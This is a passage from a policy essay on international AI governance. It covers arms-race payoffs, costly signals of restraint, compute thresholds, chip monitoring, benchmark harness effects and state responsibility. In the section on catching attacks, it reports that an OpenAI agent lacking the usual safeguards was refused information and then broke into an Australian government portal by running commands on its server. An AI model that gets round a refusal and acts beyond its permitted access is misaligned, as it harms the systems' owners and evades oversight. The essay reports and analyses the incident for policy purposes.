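The figures are Norland's payoffs. If its rival is racing, Norland does better to race too. Tan's main point is that the risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. If its rival has stopped, Norland does better to stop as well, because then there is no race to cause a catastrophe, provided the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about 6.7 times the gain from winning.

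So a limit can be in both states' interest, but only if each believes the other is keeping it, which Roussel and his co-authors call a world of trust. This gives an agreed limit an advantage over a unilateral capability trigger, which offers Norland no assurance that its rivals have stopped. Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe AI and sharing the gains with the loser. Sharing the gains would also reduce the fear that makes states want to attack a leader.

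### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest assume that the United States may build powerful AI anyway. They ask how it could persuade its rivals that it would not use this AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling" them. If the rivals believed this, they could respond to what the United States did with its AI and would have less reason to attack before the AI was finished.

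China may not need complete confidence in American restraint to refrain from attacking. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would go on to trample China. The combined risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. If China would attack only when the risk exceeded 5 per cent, halving the last figure would reduce the risk to 3 per cent and avert the attack. But if China was certain that AI could provide the advantage and that the United States would gain it first, the risk would start at 40 per cent, and ordinary reassurance would not be enough. Patell and Guest accept that it is hard to make restraint credible in a case like this.

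They examine four kinds of costly signal, which are actions that would make a promise more believable because they involve some cost.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if the state breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if it lied |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever the state does later | Resources it spends on reassurance and cannot recover |
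| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing payments to maintain a commitment |
| Reducible costs | Now, but the state recovers some if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs can even signal aggressive intentions. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 30 to an America that means to behave well and 80 to one that plans to dominate everyone later. Both would accept a sunk cost of 20, but only the aggressive America would accept one of 40, because it has more to gain from being left alone. Installment costs have a similar problem.

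Assets in escrow work better in principle. In the same example, an aggressive America expects to gain an extra 50 by trampling its rivals, so it would keep its promise if it stood to lose a deposit of 60. An America that meant to behave well would expect to get the deposit back, so it would lose little by paying it.

Both promises and deposits face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If superintelligence raised the gain from domination from 50 to 5,000, a deposit of 60 would no longer matter. A country that had outgrown the international system might also care much less about its reputation. The type shift problem is that a country's aims can change, because new leaders take office or because the same leaders become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Jervis's warning about successors applies here, with the added difficulty that nobody has ever held so much power.

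### Making abuse impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by removing the option of trampling. The United States could build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that had those abilities but always refused to use them to threaten another country's survival. A convincing guarantee would reassure rivals completely, whoever governed the United States later.

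Patell and Guest acknowledge several difficulties. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would need to check the systems they knew about and rule out secret ones. An AI that did only peaceful research might still invent something with military uses. Even a well-behaved system could help to build a successor without the same restrictions, and a method strong enough to prevent this could also make bad principles permanent.

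A more modest proposal for the near future is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how an AI should behave. A government could rewrite the specifications, so this would be only a weak signal by itself. It is recommended in combination with other measures, including diplomacy and changes in how the government makes decisions about AI. Repeated talks can help with the type shift problem because they give rivals fresh evidence about American aims, though a government can give private assurances it doesn't mean.

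Restraint can therefore involve limits on capability as well as conduct. A promise not to attack leaves a state's power unchanged, but a state that guarantees its AI cannot design certain weapons limits its own capability. The more decisive the advantage a state could gain, the more its promise must resemble a capability limit to be believable. Ordinary promises and repeated dealings would be worth much more when the possible advantage is smaller, which is more likely between nuclear powers if Fearon's argument is right.

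### Dialogue, standards and trade

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, with another exchange planned by November. Neither measure commits either country to act when the other reaches a certain capability or does something harmful, so neither is a trigger. But they could reduce mistakes under either kind of trigger. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network, officials could use the channel to explain before China treated it as an attack.

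The staged version of the MIRI plan also begins with modest steps, including a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks against critical infrastructure. This is a conduct rule. The two countries would accept limits on training only later. This order makes sense because a promise about attacks requires less access to each other's secrets than limits on training would. However, the limits would come too late if AI capability grew faster than trust between the two countries.

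In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think ordinary arms control would be too intrusive, because military and civilian AI are often the same. They instead suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to comply, such as keeping access to profitable markets. The cartel would make rules based on purpose more practical, but it would not help much if a general civilian system could provide a decisive advantage.

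The law professor Peter Salib has proposed throttling trade, which could serve as a response between talks and sabotage. Unlike a total embargo, throttling lets other states reduce trade gradually and restore it as the danger recedes. They could use either trigger, cutting supplies when Norland's AI capability passes a set level or when Norland uses AI to coerce someone. Throttling would work only while Norland still needed what they sold, so they would have to begin before AI made Norland largely self-sufficient.

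| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Capability: a bid for sole dominance in AI | Each rival state | Sabotage, rising to physical attack |
| Chip export controls | Capability: a chip's performance and destination | Exporting governments | Refusal or licensing of sales |
| MIRI draft, for members | Agreed limit: training above the thresholds | The US–China council, or any party under Article XII | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or attack |
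| MIRI draft, for outsiders | Capability: activities aimed at superintelligence | Any party | Sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Mainly capability: the approach of AI-enabled dominance | Several sovereign states | Deterrence based on MAIM |
| Restraint | Conduct, with self-imposed limits on capability | The leading state makes the commitment and its rivals judge it | Loss of reputation or deposited assets if it breaks its word |
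| AI cartel | Purpose: failure to keep military AI distinguishable | Leading states and companies | Exclusion from markets |
| US–China dialogue | None | Both governments | Talks and explanations of incidents |

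## Can AI capability and AI-enabled aggression be detected in time?

A large AI training run is fairly easy to detect, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is harder to tell what the finished model can do, or how much power it gives the state that has it. An AI-enabled break-in can be over within hours. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government found out only because the company emailed it almost twelve weeks later.

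### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is set in training operations (FLOP). Their number is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban new training. Inspectors can estimate this total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without seeing the model.

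This figure does not show how well the developers used those operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes measuring better methods by how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability, or by how much they increase the capability a given amount of compute produces. Such progress weakens a fixed threshold because a permitted training run can come to produce an ability that once required a forbidden one, and models trained at the limit keep improving.

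*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The table applies these halving times to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
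|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2.5 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10²² | 4.7 years |
| 14.3 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.9 years |

The last column matters because the MIRI draft requires no approval for runs of up to 10²² FLOP. On the central estimate, Norland could match today's largest permitted model in under five years without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, within this range, and point out that the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. A ceiling of 16 chips would then have to fall below one chip in about two and a half years.

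A steady yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. Scher and colleagues cite a much smaller estimate, a 7.2-fold saving, but even that equals about two years of ordinary progress in one step. A threshold could therefore work for years and then fail suddenly. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but after thirty days either the United States or China could veto the change.

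Gains from better methods also depend on the scale of the training run. The same study suggests that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, methods may have improved only about twentyfold in ten years, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. This is only slightly reassuring, because 10²⁴ FLOP was a large run for most of that decade, so a developer who kept to the limit could still use most of the gains.

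Developers can also improve a model without more training by letting it do more computation for each answer. Daley (2026) mentions this in *Proving the Negative* when he argues that training compute is a practical warning sign but not a measure of capability. He still supports monitoring it for now because it can give a warning before the model is finished.

### What tests can show

A trigger could instead depend on a model's test scores, but those depend heavily on how the testers set up the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules and goals a model has to work out for itself. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 per cent with another. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes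 it chooses to keep, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. With Astra set to low reasoning effort, the gap was even larger, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

If Norland's neighbours had agreed to act when a model scored 80 per cent, Astra would have fallen below the threshold on the standard harness and above it with different settings. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. But a government that wanted to use Astra would presumably choose the settings that worked best, so the higher score is a better guide to danger. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model. Foreign testers who did not know the best settings could easily underestimate a model, and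 its developers would have a reason not to help them if a high score brought penalties.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence of general learning ability, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can match people at learning any skill.

The research organisation METR measures AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the data would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent.

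In January, METR (2026) put the usual error in its horizon measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be as short as 8 or as long as 32. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's abilities in software development are doubling every seven months. If horizons grow at that rate, a trigger set at 16 hours could go off seven months early or late. METR also needs at least one or two weeks for each evaluation and does not test every important model.

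### From a model's score to a state's power

Other states care about what a model's owner can do with it, which a test of the model alone does not measure. Suppose Norland and Southland have the same model, but Norland has enough chips to run a million copies at once and Southland only a thousand. The model gets the same score in both countries, yet Norland can search far more foreign networks for weaknesses or do far more weapons research. Norland also needs factories, trained staff and armed forces to turn that research into military power.

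Laboratory tasks are also simpler than most real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and clear measures of success, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A model could therefore be dangerously good at hacking but poor at military planning, and an average of its scores would hide the difference.

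The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that counting and capping does not suit AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to treating a test score like a number of warheads. It is less convincing against limits on chips, because chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them.

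Fist and colleagues point out that much of the best information on how far companies have automated AI research stays inside those companies. They want governments to decide in advance what level of automation would be dangerous, but no rule requires companies to disclose most of the relevant facts. This is a serious problem for MAIM because its most important warning sign is automated research. Chinese officials will have to rely on spies to track American companies' progress if even American officials cannot see it.

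### Monitoring chips

The MIRI draft deals with these problems by monitoring hardware. Each state would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. Each state would then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Officials could search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, and interviews with people who build data centres.

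If Norland had a million chips and inspectors could count them to within 1 per cent, 10,000 could still be missing, which is a dangerous number. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ FLOP. The times are scaled from Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 chips, assuming that larger clusters are equally efficient. The last column gives their judgement of how hard each cluster would be to find.

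| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

Large sites are the easiest to find, but they could finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish four such runs in that time. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, which the draft requires. Small hidden clusters are slower, so investigators would have more time to find them, but better algorithms would shorten that time every year.

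Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, so that none disappeared on the way. Very few companies can make these chips, which would make them easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025), and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. China's own chip industry is harder to track. Two outside estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50 per cent.

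Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check whether the operator is training a new model or only running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on slow ones. They could also use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator had declared. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that could securely report their own use would allow less intrusive checks, but Scher and colleagues think such chips may take two to five years to develop.

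Supporters of monitoring disagree about how reliable these checks would be. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* claims that inspectors with simple tools could make an unapproved run as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that a determined cheat might defeat indirect methods, especially as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. The air-traffic comparison is fair for a declared data centre, but not for one that inspectors don't know about. Military and intelligence sites would also be harder to check, because the draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to them.

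The ceiling of 16 chips outside monitored sites affects almost no private individuals, but Norland might try to evade it by putting 16 chips in each of 63 buildings, about 1,000 in all. If the chips could efficiently train one model together, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Slow connections between buildings make this difficult today, and the draft would ban research into solving this problem. The ceiling will remain effective only while that research fails or the ban on it works.

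### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley imagines a more modest bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting AI. Both might want this if they expected any lead to be temporary, since the bargain would spare them from having to prepare for a surprise. A state that expected a decisive and lasting advantage would have little reason to join.

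His main argument is that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Suppose Norland reports every month how much its largest data centres have been used. One report may show only that no undeclared run took place. But three years of reports, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might also reveal how often Norland starts training a new model, how reliable its electricity is and how fast it could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Better AI would help Southland find both a forbidden run and these other details in the data. Norland therefore also has to consider what Southland might learn by using future AI systems to analyse old reports.

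Norland will therefore want to share less information, which leaves Southland less certain that Norland is complying. Politicians in Southland who dislike the agreement can cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which make Norland worry more about spying. Daley notes that opponents of a nuclear test ban used real technical doubts in this way. They emphasised that a state might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, while supporters emphasised how hard this would be to do in secret.

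This argument extends Coe and Vaynman's point about the danger of inspections. It is plausible, but Daley does not show that the cycle would usually prevent an agreement. Better technology can also reduce the conflict if it reveals only whether a state has complied. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants monitoring systems to have it. He also wants the inspected state to be able to check what they reveal. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. Daley also proposes that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate limits. Scientists did this with methods for monitoring nuclear tests, though it took them two decades.

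Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to give about a year's warning. For a site with 10,000 chips, the warning might be only about a day, so the parties would have to agree on their response in advance.

### Catching an AI-enabled attack

Attributing an ordinary cyber attack can already take months or years. AI could make an attacker's code and working hours less useful as evidence, because an agent can write new code for each target and work at any time. Knowing which model was used may not identify the attacker either. A person in Norland might use an American model on rented chips in a third country to attack Southland.

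The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal shows how late the evidence can arrive, although it is not an example of state aggression. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. When the agent was refused certain information, it found a way to make a government statistics site's server run its commands without a password. It read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives most of the dates, using documents that a minister released in November.

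| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
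| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A hostile state would not have sent that email, and if the agent had been stealing secrets or damaging records, any response by other governments would have come too late to prevent the harm. Only the portal's own defences, which failed, could have stopped the agent.

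The early assessments also changed, so a government that had chosen its response in the first week would have relied on an incomplete account. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it not public.

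AI companies' records may be the best new source of evidence. OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. An American bill introduced in July would make companies report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If it had applied here, OpenAI might have reported the break-in about 26 days sooner, but the bill would not have shortened the 54 days before its security team recorded the incident. A report to American officials would have helped Australia only if someone had passed it on. Neither company records nor the bill would expose a state that ran its own model and kept the records secret.

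Even slow attribution can be useful against a long campaign. If Norland's agents attacked a different hospital every day for three months, evidence from the first few victims could help protect the rest.

### When a company's agent acts unbidden

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders. It is responsible for a private company's act if the company was following its instructions or was under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. The fact that OpenAI is an American company is therefore not enough to make the Medicare break-in an act of the United States. Nothing in the public record suggests that the American government ordered or knew of the break-in, and OpenAI says its staff did not intend it.

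The answer would probably be different if the agent had belonged to an American military unit. A state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they exceed orders, so a government should not escape blame by saying that its software exceeded instructions. International courts have not yet applied this rule to AI agents, but the opposite rule would reward governments for giving their agents vague instructions and little supervision.

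A government may also be at fault for failing to control a private company. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, though states disagree about how far this duty extends to cyber operations. In June the United States probably did not know what OpenAI's agent was doing. But it now knows that such agents can break into foreign systems, and Australia would have a stronger complaint if the break-ins continued and the United States did nothing.

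Australia treated the incident mainly as a dispute with the company. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce would consider whether the break-in was a crime. The government also began to consider requiring companies to report such incidents. This response was sensible because the harm was small and there was no sign that a state was involved.

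A conduct trigger that covered every AI break-in would treat accidents as aggression, but one that covered only attacks ordered by a government would let governments blame their attacks on companies. A better rule would cover ordered attacks and also require governments to make their companies report break-ins, preserve the records and prevent repeats. Refusing to do this would itself break the rule, even if nobody could prove that the state had ordered the original attack.

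### Matching the response to the evidence

The table gives the strongest response that each signal could reasonably justify without other evidence.

| Signal | What remains uncertain | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| A high test score | Whether the state can use the ability, and for what | Warning |
| Unexplained chips or electricity use | What the chips are doing | Request for inspection |
| An undeclared cluster or refused inspection, in breach of a treaty | Whether forbidden training has taken place | Limited sanctions |
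| Proven training above an agreed limit | What the model can do, and its owner's aims | Broad sanctions |
| A company agent's unordered break-in | Whether the company's government knew | Warning and demand for records |
| Repeated break-ins that a government refuses to stop | Whether it ordered them | Sanctions |
| An AI-enabled armed attack clearly traced to a state | Whether more attacks will follow | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

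No signal of AI capability by itself supports an attack. Suppose Southland is 90 per cent sure that Norland is training a forbidden model. It sees a 30 per cent chance that the model would give Norland a decisive advantage, and a 40 per cent chance that Norland would then use that advantage for aggression. The probability of such aggression is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 11 per cent. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 12 per cent, because most of the doubt is about what would happen after training. If Southland instead feared that Norland would lose control of its AI, Norland's aims would matter less, but the chance of losing control is just as hard to observe.

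Even if the feared result were human extinction, Southland would have to weigh that 11 per cent against the risk that bombing a nuclear power's data centres would start a catastrophic war.

Sanctions are too slow if a forbidden run takes only days. At declared sites, the most useful quick response is the draft's requirement to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. It takes effect at once, and the operator can switch the chips back on if the alarm was false. Switching them off requires the cooperation of the state that has the chips, or a way to disable them remotely. Against a hidden site in a state that refuses inspectors, other governments would have no response that was quick, mild and likely to work.
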